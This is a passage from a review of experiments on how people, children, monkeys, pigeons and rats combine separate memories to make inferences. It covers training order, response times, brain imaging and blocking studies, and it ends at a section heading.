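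Bowman and colleagues reasoned that a face is more likely to bring an earlier one to mind, and so encourage integration, if the two look alike. They made the faces by blending photographs. Participants learned from feedback that two men lived in the same city, and where one of them went on holiday. They then guessed where the other went, and choosing the same place counted as generalisation. Afterwards they said whether they had seen each combination of face and scenes in training, in the test, in both or never. The untaught combination had appeared only in the test, so answering "both" was a false memory.

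| How much the two faces had in common | Generalised (chance is 50%) | False memory of having seen the pairing in training |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no shared photograph | 44% | 40% |
| Experiment 1: half of each face from a shared photograph | 73% | 58% |
| Experiment 2: 1% shared | 56% | 42% |
| Experiment 2: 25% shared | 52% | 39% |
| Experiment 2: 50% shared | 73% | 53% |
| Experiment 2: 75% shared | 80% | 76% |

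In Experiment 1, resemblance raised both generalisation and false memory, as one would expect if it encouraged people to merge the two men. In Experiment 2, people generalised significantly more at 50% resemblance than at 1%, but did not have significantly more false memories. This is weak evidence that resemblance affects the two measures differently, because a direct test found no sign that it did.

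The figures for 75% turned out to have a simpler cause. In a third experiment, 33 people took a recognition test straight after training. The test included new faces made with the same shared photograph. At 75%, people accepted more than 90% of the new faces as old, so they almost certainly could not tell the two men apart. Someone who mistakes the second man for the first and chooses the beach for him is recalling a taught fact about the wrong person. At the lower levels, people recognised over 85% of the old faces and accepted fewer than 10% of the new ones, so their generalisations at 50% were probably real.

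It is hard to tell when these false memories formed. Carpenter and Schacter asked the source questions after a test in which people had seen each untaught combination six times. In Experiment 1, people did not generalise between dissimilar faces, yet they claimed to have seen 40% of the untaught combinations in training. They claimed this for at most 25% of any kind of rearranged combination, which had appeared in neither training nor the test. Some of the false memories may therefore come from the repeated testing. Bowman and colleagues mention another possibility, that a participant thought of the pairing during training and later mistook the thought for something on the screen. Such an error would be a sign of integrative encoding, but it would not show that any detail had been lost.

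People also generalise more, and make more errors, when the things they learn are related in meaning. Melega and Sheldon (2023), in *Conceptual relatedness promotes memory generalization at the cost of detailed recollection*, taught people to match objects with outdoor scenes. Some objects that shared a scene were related, such as a pencil and scissors, and others were not, such as a keyboard and a toothbrush. In their third experiment, people chose the expected scene on 91% of untaught trials in the related condition and 77% in the unrelated one. In the related condition, they also wrongly accepted more pictures that closely resembled the objects they had seen, 54% against 46%. The first two experiments gave broadly the same result.

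Melega and Sheldon describe this as generalisation at the expense of detail. But they compared conditions and, as they acknowledge, did not check whether memory was less precise for the objects people had generalised about. Two pieces of office equipment may be easier to confuse with other office equipment, whether or not anyone generalises between them. To show a trade-off, they would need to find more errors, within the related condition, for the objects people had generalised about.

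People also chose the expected scene for objects that had not appeared in training, such as a ruler after learning about a pencil. They could not have linked that ruler to a scene during training, so Melega and Sheldon thought it more likely that people made an inference at test. Some of the processing must happen at test, but it could start from a memory of the pencil or from a more general memory that office supplies went with that scene.

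### Children who generalise early

Young children are a useful test case because they generalise well before they are good at remembering particular events. If generalising depended on combining memories of those events, they should find it hard.

In *Contingency of semantic generalization on episodic specificity varies across development* (Ngo, Benear and colleagues, 2021), children aged 3 to 8 and young adults saw cartoon characters collecting their favourite things. One character, Luntik, might find a drum, a guitar, a horn and an accordion on four different stages. The generalisation question asked which of three new objects Luntik would add to his collection. Other questions tested memory for which instrument he had found on a particular stage, which instruments had appeared, and what colour they were. Knowing that Luntik liked music did not help with the stage question, because all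 three options were instruments he had collected.

Adults were more likely to generalise correctly about a character when they remembered which object had gone with which place. The researchers found no such link in children, but at every age, people who remembered which instruments they had seen were more likely to generalise correctly. Ngo and colleagues concluded that there may be several routes to generalisation and that adults rely more on the full detail of past events. The age groups did not differ on the stage question, so the difference between adults and children was not simply due to children having worse memory for places.

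The adult sample in this comparison is small. Ngo and colleagues tested 29 adults and left out nine whose perfect scores make it impossible to see what their success depends on. The children had also practised all four kinds of question before the experiment, but the adults had not, so the children may have studied the pictures differently. The researchers list this difference and the fixed order of the memory tests as limitations.

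A larger study found that children do rely on particular memories for some generalisations. Karjack, Newcombe and Ngo (2025), in *The dependence of children's generalization on episodic memory varies with age*, showed 121 children aged 3 to 8 a series of animals moving into two towns. Three horses went to different spots around a castle in one town, and the other mammals in that town had places of their own. Birds went to the other town. The children then chose homes for three unfamiliar animals (a new horse, a baby horse and a pig) and matched familiar animals with a new castle. Finally, they dragged each original animal back to where it had gone, and the researchers measured how far off they were.

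Children who put the horses back more accurately were more likely to choose correctly for a new horse, a baby horse or a new castle. The link held even among 3- to 5-year-olds and grew stronger with age. Karjack and colleagues found no such link for the pig, which required children to notice that mammals went to one town. They suggest that children answer questions about horses from memories of particular horses, and questions about mammals from a summary built up over many animals.

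The way memory was measured makes the first half of this conclusion less secure. A child who has forgotten Peggy the horse but knows that horses live at the castle will put Peggy at the castle and score well for memory. The task therefore measures general knowledge as well as memory for the event. Memory for the exact spot beside the castle is a purer test, because a child cannot work it out from a general rule. When Karjack and colleagues looked only at cases where a child had put all three horses in the right place, accuracy about the exact spot no longer predicted generalisation. They took this to mean that children need to remember the place but not the exact spot. The same result would also be expected if the children had stored a rule about horses. However, the older children were close to perfect on both tasks, so there was little variation for any measure to predict.

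Younger children also generalised correctly more often than older ones when their memory for the original animals was unreliable. Memory counted as unreliable unless the child had a perfect score for all three horses. A child who remembered two of the three at the castle would therefore be in this group, even though those two memories would be enough to send a fourth horse there.

The evidence on the pig is weaker than it looks. Karjack and colleagues report a Bayes factor, the strength of evidence for one model over another, of about nine trillion in favour of no link. But their printed formula subtracts the two models' scores in the wrong order for that reading. With 906 trials and four extra parameters, their method could give at most about 800,000 in favour of no link, so there must be an error somewhere. They estimate the link for the pig as close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.35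 to 0.26, compared with −1.38 for the new horse. This suggests a real difference between the two questions, although children could guess the right answer about the pig half the time because there were only two options.

Even a real difference could arise without a summary. Suppose a child stores only separate animals, remembers the home of each with a probability of 0.3, and needs to recall just one relevant animal to answer. The child will remember at least one of the three horses 66% of the time, and at least one of the twelve mammals 99% of the time. If the probability is 0.5 instead, the first figure rises to 88%, while the second can hardly improve. Memory for individual animals would then predict success with horses but not with pigs, although the child used the same kind of memory for both.

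## What do response speed, difficulty and training order reveal?

Besides memory for the original episodes, researchers can measure how much effort an inference takes. To choose between B and E in a ranking, someone who remembers only neighbouring pairs has to recall that B beats C, that C beats D and that D beats E. Each recall takes time and may fail, so people should be slower and less accurate on questions that span more links.

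Someone who has stored the whole ranking can compare two positions in it, and a wider gap should make that easier. If they remember each position with a typical error (standard deviation) of one and a half places, they will order B and D correctly 83% of the time, B and E 92%, and B and F 97%. People and animals usually choose more accurately between items that are further apart, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect.

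### Are untaught answers slower?

The simplest test compares response times for taught and untaught questions. In acquired equivalence, Shohamy and Wagner found that people who generalised strongly answered both equally fast, as if the untaught pairing were already in memory. Later experiments have not reproduced this.

*Retrieval-based inference in the acquired equivalence paradigm* (2024) describes an experiment in which 107 students learned from feedback which scenes various faces preferred, then answered each question six times without feedback. They took longer over the untaught pairings, and the delay was no smaller among those who generalised most. De Araujo Sanchez and Zeithamova had earlier tried to repeat Shohamy and Wagner's experiment and also found a large delay, even among the best generalisers.

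The experiment also varied the wrong answers. For half of the students, each question came with the same wrong scene every time, so a face appeared equally often with the right scene and the wrong one, and only the feedback could teach the pairing. For the other half, the wrong scene changed, so they could also notice which scene appeared most often with a face. The students who saw changing wrong scenes learned the taught pairings better and generalised more. But in the first round of the test they chose the expected scene for untaught pairings only about 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and their scores rose over the later rounds. The students who saw the same wrong scenes stayed at chance throughout.

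The slow answers and rising scores could mean that students were combining separate memories during the test and storing the results. But the expected scene appeared with the face in every round while the wrong scene changed, so students could also have learned the pairing from the test. A researcher who averaged the six rounds would have attributed to training some knowledge that students gained during the test.

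Neither slow nor fast responses clearly show whether people had already stored a link or inferred it at test. People may be slow on an untaught pairing even if they have stored the link, because it is weaker than a taught one or because they hesitate over two items they have never seen together. Chaining can also be fast. In the REMERGE calculation, the network already favoured the right answer on its second pass. If a pass took a few tens of milliseconds, the inference would add perhaps a tenth of a second to a response that takes a second or more. By the second or third time a question comes up, people may remember their earlier answer.

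### Equal inference, different memories

If someone has linked A and C in memory, they should find it harder to recognise that A and C never appeared together. Zhou, Tandoc and colleagues (2020) used this idea to compare two training orders in *Interleaving facilitates the rapid formation of distributed representations*.

Their participants learned 12 pairs of unfamiliar objects by making up a quick story about each pair. The pairs formed six A–B–C triplets. For three triplets, the A–B and B–C pairs alternated, mixed in with other pairs. For the other three, all 30 showings of A–B came before the first showing of B–C. In a rapid test, participants then judged whether two objects had appeared as a pair. In a slower test, they had up to seven seconds to choose which of two objects was indirectly related to a third.

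In Experiment 2, objects appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, and participants judged whether each seemed heavier than the one before. Nothing marked where one pair ended and the next began, so participants could learn the pairs only from which objects kept appearing one after the other.

| | Experiment 1a (26 people) | Experiment 1b (54 people) | Experiment 2, hidden pairs (43 people) |
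|---|---|---|---|
| Inference accuracy after interleaving | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Inference accuracy after blocking | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Is the difference in accuracy significant? | No | No | Yes |
| Slower to reject A–C after interleaving? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More false "yes" answers to A–C after interleaving? | Yes | No | Yes |

The rapid test suggests that the two training orders left different memories, since people took longer to reject A–C pairs from interleaved triplets. Accuracy on the inference question in the first two experiments gives little evidence of this difference. Zhou and colleagues concluded that interleaving had given A and C overlapping codes, as in the slower-learning route of the C-HORSE model. REMERGE, as Kumaran and McClelland built it, performs the same after either order.

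This is the clearest case so far of different memories supporting similar inference, but two things complicate it. Accuracy may not be quite equal, because inference was slightly better after interleaving in both experiments and combining the two tests gives a p-value of about 0.06. Chaining might also slow people down, because seeing A and C together could bring B to mind through both pair memories and make A and C feel connected. This would happen less if one of the memories was weak, and in Experiment 1a people recognised only 83% of the blocked A–B pairs, compared with 97% of the blocked B–C pairs. But average recognition of taught pairs was almost the same after interleaving (92%) and blocking (90%), so weak memories are probably not the whole explanation.

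With hidden pairs, only interleaving produced inference above chance. Zhou and colleagues had predicted this because a system that quickly stores every co-occurrence also stores the accidental ones. If the blanket usually follows the coffee but once follows a clock, chaining can lead from the clock to the cherries. Slower learning gives more weight to frequent pairings. The result depends on a selected group, since the researchers excluded 61 of the 104 participants for poor recognition of the pairs or for missing too many of the weight judgements. The rapid test is also harder to interpret here, because participants falsely answered "yes" to interleaved A–C pairs no more often than to unrelated pairs.

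In *Building integrated representations through interleaved learning*, Zhou, Singh and colleagues (2023) again concluded from a series of behavioural experiments that interleaving helps people form memories that link related experiences directly, and that interleaving matters most when people have to extract the pairings from noisy experience.

### A link that appears after a day

Tompary and Davachi (2024), in *Integration of overlapping sequences emerges with consolidation*, also tested for a link between objects without asking people about it. People watched a stream of objects in which, for example, an umbrella and then a kettle were always followed by either a drum or a lamp. The drum and the lamp never appeared in the same sequence. Later, people only had to say whether each object was old or new. If they had linked the drum to the lamp, seeing one should speed up their response to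 the other, an effect called priming.

Tompary and Davachi had people learn one set of sequences a day before the test and another just before it. In both experiments, with 71 and 24 people, priming appeared for the older set but not for the recent one, as if a link had formed overnight. However, the difference in priming between the two sets was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.11 and 0.26). A significant effect in only one condition does not show that the conditions differ, and Tompary and Davachi advise caution about claiming that the effect emerges only after a delay.

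In the second experiment, when asked directly which objects went together, people chose the right partner 63% of the time for the older set and 64% for the recent one. Perhaps people could work out the recent links when asked but had not yet formed links that could speed up an unrelated judgement. The direct question may also have been the more sensitive measure. Priming does not prove that people had stored a direct link between the drum and the lamp, because the drum might quickly bring the kettle to mind, and the kettle the lamp.

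### Do longer chains make inference harder?

The inferences in these experiments all took the same small number of steps. Berens and Bird could vary the number because the untaught pairs in their ranking of seven wall textures were two, three or four places apart. Their 34 participants learned one ranking a day before a brain scan and another just before it.

Half of the participants had interleaved training, with all six premises in random order. The others had what Berens and Bird call progressive training, which began with 17 trials of A over B, then mixed in B over C, C over D, and so on down the ranking without dropping earlier pairs. Each premise appeared 60 times under both schedules. In the scanner, participants answered every taught and untaught question eight times without feedback.

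Progressive and interleaved learners remembered the premises about equally well, but the progressive learners were much better at inference. Accuracy on untaught pairs rose with the distance between the items (p = 0.035), as expected if people compare positions in a stored ranking. Yet people took longer over untaught pairs than taught ones, especially after interleaved training, and this pattern fits on-demand integration better. Unlike Ellenbogen and colleagues, Berens and Bird found no improvement in inference after a night's delay, although people responded faster to the ranking they had learned the day before.

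A rise in accuracy with distance can mislead, because the widest pairs may happen to involve premises that people know especially well. Berens and Bird therefore used two models that predict each person's inferences from how well that person knew each premise. Let r be the probability of recalling a premise, which they estimated from the person's eight answers to it. Let κ be the probability that the person uses memory on an inference trial at all instead of guessing. The models give g, the probability of reaching the answer from memory:

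AND model: g = κ × (product of r for every premise between the two items)

OR model: g = κ × (1 − (1 − r for the first premise) × (1 − r for the last premise))

To choose B over E in the AND model, a person has to recall B over C, C over D and D over E. If the probability of recalling each is 0.8 and κ is 1, then g is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. In the OR model, recalling either B over C, which favours B, or D over E, which counts against E, is enough, so g is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. In both models, a person who doesn't reach the answer from memory guesses and is right half the time.

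One premise is enough only for someone who already knows that the textures run in a line from B through C and D to E, and so needs only to learn which end wins. Without that knowledge, the fact that B beat C does not show whether B would beat E, since E also beat something. The OR model therefore depends on a stored structure, although its equation does not include one.

Neither model predicts the rise in accuracy with distance if people know all the premises equally well. Comparing positions in an imprecisely remembered ranking, with the same error as in the earlier example, does:

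| Untaught pair | Links | AND model | OR model | Imprecise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 2 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| B and E | 3 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| B and F | 4 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The OR model fitted people's answers better than the AND model under both training schedules, though by a smaller margin for interleaved learners. Berens and Bird concluded that people had mostly relied on structure they had stored before the test, whichever way they trained.

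This is good evidence against one kind of chaining, in which people recall each link separately and fail if they miss any, but weaker evidence against on-demand integration in general. In the AND model, each link is recalled independently. If a person who recalls one link tends to recall the others, the chance of recalling them all is higher, up to 0.8 at any distance in the example, which would give an accuracy of 0.90. Repetition could also have favoured the OR model, because people who worked out on the first trial that B beats E could remember that answer on the next seven. Berens and Bird did not intend either model to describe people's mental steps.

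### Order in the brain without correct inference

Berens and Bird also scanned people's brains. They expected that combining several memories on the spot would produce extra activity on inference trials, but they found none that fitted this account. The right hippocampus was less active on untaught pairs than on taught ones, regardless of how accurate people's inferences were. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, was more active in people and conditions with high accuracy, but for taught pairs as well as untaught ones.

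They also used representational similarity analysis, which compares patterns of brain activity to estimate which items the brain represents alike. If the brain represents the ranking, B's pattern should be more like C's than D's, and more like D's than E's. In the left hippocampus, 27 of the 34 participants showed this gradient, under both training schedules. The overall effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests. It was also not significant when Berens and Bird left out neighbouring textures, whose patterns might be similar simply because they had appeared together.

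The left medial prefrontal cortex showed a clearer gradient, which remained when neighbours were excluded, but only for the ranking people had learned that day. The gradient was strongest in people who were poor at inference and was present even in those who performed at chance. A person can therefore have something like an ordered neural code of the textures and still fail the inference trials.

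Berens and Bird suggest that the code may hold the arrangement of the textures but not the direction. Some models of the hippocampus store how close items are to each other separately from which items earn rewards. Someone with only the arrangement would know that C lies between B and D but would have to guess which of them wins. Since the two training groups did not differ overall in the strength of the code, they also suggest that progressive training helps people use a stored structure more than it helps them form one.

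The brain data did not consistently match the distance effect either. If a rise in accuracy with distance indicated a stored ranking, people with the steepest rise should have had the strongest gradient. In the left hippocampus, however, the gradient was strongest in people whose accuracy rose least or fell. The right medial prefrontal cortex showed the expected relationship, but only for the ranking from the day before. Berens and Bird had predicted neither the hippocampal result nor this restriction, and they doubt that a person's distance effect is a simple indicator of how that person generalises.

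### Could reward history explain the choices?

People and animals might also choose correctly in a ranking because some items have earned more rewards than others. In a five-item ranking taught through neighbouring pairs, however, B and D are each the correct choice half the time, so reward counts cannot determine the choice between them. For this reason, *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* calls B and D the crucial pair.

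*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes value transfer theory, which tries to explain even this choice by proposing that a losing item gains some of the value of the winner beside it. B appears beside A, which always wins, and D appears beside C, which wins only half the time. If an item's own value is the share of trials it wins, and it also gains a fifth of the value of the item that beats it, the values are 1.00 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.64 for C, 0.63 for D and 0.13 for E. A learner who picks the more valuable item will choose B over D without having compared them or stored which item beat which. The gap in value also grows with distance, so the theory can produce a distance effect.

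These values depend on how often each item earns a reward, so training one pair far more than the others should distort them. Lazareva and Wasserman tested this with pigeons, which learned the four neighbouring pairs of a five-item ranking, then had hundreds of extra trials of D over E. Computer models based on reward predicted that the birds would come to prefer D to B or be unable to choose. The pigeons still consistently chose B, as did birds trained equally on all the pairs.

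In *Transitive Inference in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)* (2017), Jensen, Alkan and colleagues gave the extra training first. Three macaques and 33 students started with only the last two items of a seven-item list, F and G, and earned rewards for choosing F. They then trained on the neighbouring pairs and every pair that included F or G, and finally on all 21 pairs. If choices followed reward history, participants should have favoured F over the new items, even though F was next to last in the list.

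The students did so at first, choosing F about 80% of the time when it first appeared beside a new item, but the preference had reversed after four presentations. The monkeys chose F less than half the time from the first such trial. They had learned many earlier lists, and may have known that an item which beats only the last one is low in the ranking. They might also have preferred new items, since they chose the newer of two items 61% of the time when neither had a history of reward. The early rewards for F did not stop either group from learning the list.

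The last phase gives some evidence against chaining. At the end of the second phase, the monkeys were still close to chance on neighbouring pairs in the middle of the list, such as C and D. Yet they were more accurate on untaught pairs that were further apart, which is hard to explain if they were joining up neighbouring pairs they barely knew. Reward history could still explain part of this effect. For a monkey that always chose correctly in the second phase, A would have been the rewarded choice in every pairing, B, C and D in three-quarters of theirs, and E in two-thirds. B and D were the only untaught pair with no difference in reward. Response times give little evidence either way, because the monkeys answered with their eyes in about a quarter of a second, close to the fastest they could manage.

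An earlier experiment by Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013), reported in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, is the hardest to explain by reward history. In one task, monkeys saw several pictures on a touchscreen and earned a reward only after touching all of them in the right order. In the other, they chose between two pictures from a ranking. Monkeys that had learned an order in one task did better with it in the other from the first trials. Because the single reward in the touching task came at the end of the list, the early pictures had not been rewarded more than the late ones. The monkeys must have learned something about order that they could use in both tasks, although the result does not show what form that knowledge took.

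### Why do studies of training order disagree?

Zhou and colleagues found that interleaving helped people link experiences, whereas Berens and Bird found that it led to worse inference than progressive training. The findings differ partly because the studies compared interleaving with different schedules. In Zhou and colleagues' blocked triplets, participants finished A–B before they saw B–C, which may be why they remembered A–B less well. Berens and Bird's progressive learners kept practising the old pairs as new ones arrived, so later learning had less chance to overwrite earlier learning. They describe this schedule as a middle ground between blocking and interleaving.

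The studies also measured different things. Zhou and colleagues found that training order changed how quickly people rejected A–C pairs but made little difference to inference when the pairs were explicit. Berens and Bird found that training order changed inference a great deal, but they detected no overall difference in how the brain encoded the ranking. Both results could be true if training order affects what people store and, separately, how well they use it.

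The material probably matters as well. A ranking is a simple structure that people can notice, especially when they see the pairs in order. In Berens and Bird's interleaved schedule, three successive trials followed the ranking (such as B over C, C over D, then D over E) only about ten times in 360 trials. Zhou and colleagues' six triplets shared no structure that people could notice. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* similarly reports that, across studies, people tend to learn better from blocks when a task follows a short rule and from interleaving when it does not.

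Even when the material is identical, people's strategies can affect whether blocking or interleaving works better. In two experiments in *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, some people were told to look for a rule and others to memorise. The rule-seekers scored higher after blocking, by 14 and 31 percentage points, and the memorisers scored higher after interleaving, by 22 and 9 points. Zhou and colleagues had asked for a story about each pair, which is closer to memorising.

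The timing of blocked training also matters. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people learned two kinds of story, with blocked training at the beginning, middle or end of otherwise interleaved practice. They learned best when the blocks came first, and a second sample gave the same result. Progressive training also starts with a block, in which people see only A over B.

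The effect of training order may also differ between learners. In *Sparse distributed memory constraints drive representational change*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025; a different Zhou) trained simple artificial networks on inference problems. Networks with little memory capacity integrated more after blocked training, while those with more capacity integrated more after interleaved training. If people vary in the same way, a single schedule could lead some participants to integrate memories and others to keep them separate, and the group average would hide this difference.

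*Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus* also found similar inference after both schedules, but the schedules' effects on the brain were the opposite of those in Zhou and colleagues' account. Participants, who each learned under both schedules, got 90% of the A–C questions right, and Zhou and colleagues note that training order made no difference to this. According to Ritvo and colleagues, activity patterns for the linked objects in the front part of the right hippocampus became more alike after blocked training and less alike after interleaved training.

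## Can changing or blocking one memory show when the link was made?

Researchers can also change one of the memories behind an inference, or silence part of the brain for an hour or two, and see whether the inference still occurs.

Weakening the memory of the blanket with cherries should stop people from connecting coffee to cherries if they go through the blanket, but not if they stored a direct link. A block while people learn the second pair should prevent a stored link but leave on-demand integration intact, as long as they still learn the pair. A block only during the test should stop people from combining memories but spare a stored link, as long as they can still retrieve it. Much of the difficulty in this research comes from meeting these two conditions.

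Most of the evidence comes from rats and mice, in a task called *sensory preconditioning*, which developed from Brogden's experiment with dogs. The animal hears a sound and then sees a light several times, and nothing else happens. Later, the light comes with a mild electric shock to the feet. Finally, the animal hears the sound alone. If it freezes (stops all movement except breathing), it has made a generalisation judgement, because the sound never came with a shock.

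Animals might also freeze because signals in general make them nervous. Wong, Westbrook and Holmes (2019), in *'Online' integration of sensory and fear memories*, checked this with 45 rats. Thirteen received sound paired with light and light paired with shock. Another 16 received the sound and the light separately, and the last 16 received the light and the shock separately. The rats with both pairings froze more to the sound than the control groups did, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the two control groups did not differ. This kind of control does not always separate inference from general fear. In Pinho, Ramon-Duaso and colleagues (2025), *Dorsal hippocampus mediates light–tone associations in male mice*, female mice froze to a tone even if it had never accompanied the light, so the researchers used only males in their brain experiments.

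### Weakening the light

The classic test is to present the light repeatedly without the shock after training, until the animal stops fearing it, a procedure psychologists call *extinction*. According to Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, Rizley and Rescorla's 1972 experiments were the first to show that fear of the sound then falls too.

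Rizley and Rescorla also reversed the order of training, pairing the light with the shock first and the sound with the light afterwards, which is called *second-order conditioning*. In this case, extinguishing the light left fear of the sound intact. The comparison shows that the method can detect a fear that no longer depends on the light. Other researchers found the same contrast with food rewards and with tastes paired with illness. In second-order conditioning, the sound probably becomes attached to the state of fear itself. There are exceptions. When pigeons learned that one coloured light went with another, extinguishing one reduced their response to the other even in second-order conditioning.

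In sensory preconditioning, extinguishing fear of the light also reduces fear of the sound. This could happen because animals go from sound to light to shock when they hear the sound, but extinction could also weaken a stored link between sound and shock. If the light reminds the rat of the sound when shock follows, it may also do so during extinction, when no shock follows, and the rat could learn that the sound is safe. Wong and colleagues make a similar assumption when they predict that presenting a light without shock would turn its partner sound into a safety signal. A fear that survives extinction, as in second-order conditioning, is much harder to explain by chaining.

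### Silencing the brain while the second memory forms

Rats need the perirhinal cortex, a strip of tissue near the hippocampus, to learn that the sound goes with the light. Learning that the light means shock depends on the basolateral amygdala. Wong, Westbrook and Holmes therefore silenced the perirhinal cortex to interfere with the memory of the sound while the rats learned normally about the light.

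The rats had eight pairings of a sound with a light and, the next day, four pairings of the light with a shock. Six rats received bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic that stops neurons from firing, in the perirhinal cortex just before the shock session. Eight received it just after, and eight received an infusion without the drug. All three groups came to fear the light. The undrugged rats froze to the sound about 15 to 28 percentage points more than the drugged rats, whose freezing did not rise significantly above its level before the sound came on.

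If rats chained the two memories at the test, the drugged rats should have feared the sound. They had learned about the sound and the light a day before the drug, and their fear of the light showed that they remembered the shock. Wong and colleagues concluded that rats link the sound to the shock while learning about the light, because the light reminds them of the sound.

The timing is less exact than that, because the effects of bupivacaine can last up to two hours and the session took about 20 minutes. Both drugged groups may therefore have had a silenced perirhinal cortex for some time after the session, and the link could have formed in that period, as the offline replay account would suggest. Wong and colleagues attribute the effect of the later infusion to consolidation, the process that stabilises a new memory. A drug that stops cells making proteins also reduced fear of the sound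 when infused after the session, though the evidence was weaker, with only six rats in each group (p = 0.038).

Another difficulty, which the researchers raised themselves, is that the rats might store the memory of the light and the shock mainly in the amygdala but also in the perirhinal cortex, and need that second copy for chaining. Silencing the perirhinal cortex would then disrupt chaining without affecting fear of the light.

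They also silenced the perirhinal cortex just before the test in seven other rats. Fear of the sound fell (p = 0.045), while fear of the light did not. This would be expected if rats combine the memories at the test, but also if they had already stored a link between sound and shock in the perirhinal cortex, because they would need that region to retrieve it. Failure after a block at the test therefore does not show that the animal was computing the answer then.

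### Eight pairings or thirty-two

The most informative experiments vary both the timing of the block and the amount of training. Wong, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of sensory and fear memories in the rat medial temporal lobe*, gave some rats eight pairings of sound and light, as before, and others 32. They expected that rats given few pairings would link the sound to the shock during learning, and that rats given many would chain the memories at the test.

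The researchers used two kinds of block. One was a drug that stops NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many kinds of learning, from working in the perirhinal cortex. The other was a disconnection, in which they destroyed the perirhinal cortex on one side of the brain and temporarily silenced the amygdala on the other, so that neither side had a working pair. Control rats had both the damage and the silencing on the same side, which left the other side intact.

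| Block | Fear of the sound after 8 pairings | Fear of the sound after 32 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| NMDA receptors, during light–shock learning | Reduced (9 blocked, 9 control; p = 0.001) | No significant change (10 blocked, 9 control; p = 0.28) |
| Disconnection, during light–shock learning | Reduced (12 blocked, 10 control; p = 0.002) | No significant change (10 blocked, 10 control; p = 0.77) |
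| Disconnection, at the test | No significant change (12 blocked, 12 control; p = 0.67) | Reduced (12 blocked, 8 control; p = 0.011) |

Fear of the light did not differ significantly in any of the six comparisons, so the blocks seem to have spared what the rats knew about the shock.

The rats with 32 pairings feared the sound more, but the strength of their fear is unlikely to explain why the drug failed to disrupt it, because the disconnection at the test reduced their fear and not the weaker fear in the other group. This crossover is the best evidence here that the two groups reached the same behaviour in different ways. It also weakens the worry about a second copy of the light–shock memory, because after 32 pairings rats could apparently chain the memories even though the drug had blocked NMDA receptors in the perirhinal cortex while they learned about the shock.

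Wong and colleagues ran the two amounts of training as separate experiments and did not test the difference between them directly. Their statistics imply that the blocks lowered fear of the sound by roughly 1.3 to 2 standard deviations in the three comparisons with an effect, and that no difference exceeded about half a standard deviation in the others. The contrast is therefore probably real, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with about ten rats per group. The 32 pairings also took four days and the eight took one, so the rats with more pairings had more nights to consolidate them.

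Wong and colleagues suggest that the rats gradually learn the order of events. After eight pairings, the sound and the light remind the rat of each other. After 32, the rat knows that the light follows the sound and that nothing follows the light, so the light no longer recalls the sound. This explains why the link stops forming during learning, but it is less clear why the rats cannot chain after eight pairings. If each stimulus recalls the other, the sound should recall the light at the test, and the light should recall the shock. Perhaps the sound recalls the light too weakly. In *Integrating past experiences*, a commentary on the study, Leir and Gardner (2025) also consider the reason for the switch unresolved. Wong and colleagues propose presenting the light before the sound. The light should then keep recalling the sound however many pairings the rats have, so blocking the perirhinal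 cortex during light–shock learning should reduce fear of the sound even after 32.

Their account also has to explain the extinction results. In Rizley and Rescorla's procedure, eight pairings of sound and light are enough for sensory preconditioning, and the account implies that rats trained this briefly store a link between sound and shock. Fear of the sound should then have survived extinction of the light, unless extinction also weakened the stored link. This could happen if the light recalls the sound during both conditioning and extinction. The account would then fit both sets of results, but the extinction result would no longer be evidence for chaining.

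### Changing what the chain leads to

Another method is to change the value of the outcome. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) taught rats that cue A preceded cue B, and then that B preceded sugar pellets. The rats went to the food cup when they heard A. The researchers then put some of the rats off the pellets by making them ill soon after eating them. The first two times they heard A, these rats responded less than rats that had been made ill a day after eating.

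Hart and colleagues take this as evidence for inference at the test rather than a value that A had acquired during training. Gostolupce and colleagues describe a similar experiment as a test of whether the first cue has become linked to the outcome. They disagree because devaluation rules out only some kinds of stored memory. If a rat had stored only that A is good, A should have kept some of its appeal. But a rat that had stored a direct link from A to the pellets would lose interest in A as soon as it disliked the pellets, just as a rat that inferred the pellets through B would.

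To separate these two, an experiment must change the middle of the chain but not the outcomes. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared both kinds of change in people. In outline, participants learn that place 1 leads to place 3 and then to place 5, where they earn a large reward, say $10, while place 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, where they earn $1. They come to prefer place 1. Next, they start only from places 3 and 4 and discover a change. In one condition, the rewards at 5 and 6 have swapped. In the other, the rewards are the same, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Either way, place 2 is now the better start, although participants have not been back to it.

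Someone who works out each route afresh should switch to place 2 in both conditions, and someone who has stored only how good each starting place was should switch in neither. The researchers were interested in a third possibility, the *successor representation*, which is a stored prediction of the places that will follow:

value of a starting place = Σ (expected visits to each later place × current reward there)

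After the rewards swap, this learner still expects to go from 1 to 5 and from 2 to 6. It now values place 1 at 1 × $1 and place 2 at 1 × $10, so it switches to place 2. After the routes swap, its stored prediction is out of date. It still expects place 1 to lead to 5 and to be worth $10, so it stays with place 1.

People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, as expected if they rely partly on stored predictions. They still adjusted somewhat to changed routes, so some fresh computation probably contributed too. A successor representation stores such predictions and resembles an A–C memory, because it links the start directly to what comes two steps later. The comparison between rewards and routes is fair only if people learned both changes equally well. If new routes are harder to learn, people will adjust less to them even without any stored prediction.

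### Did the block damage a premise?

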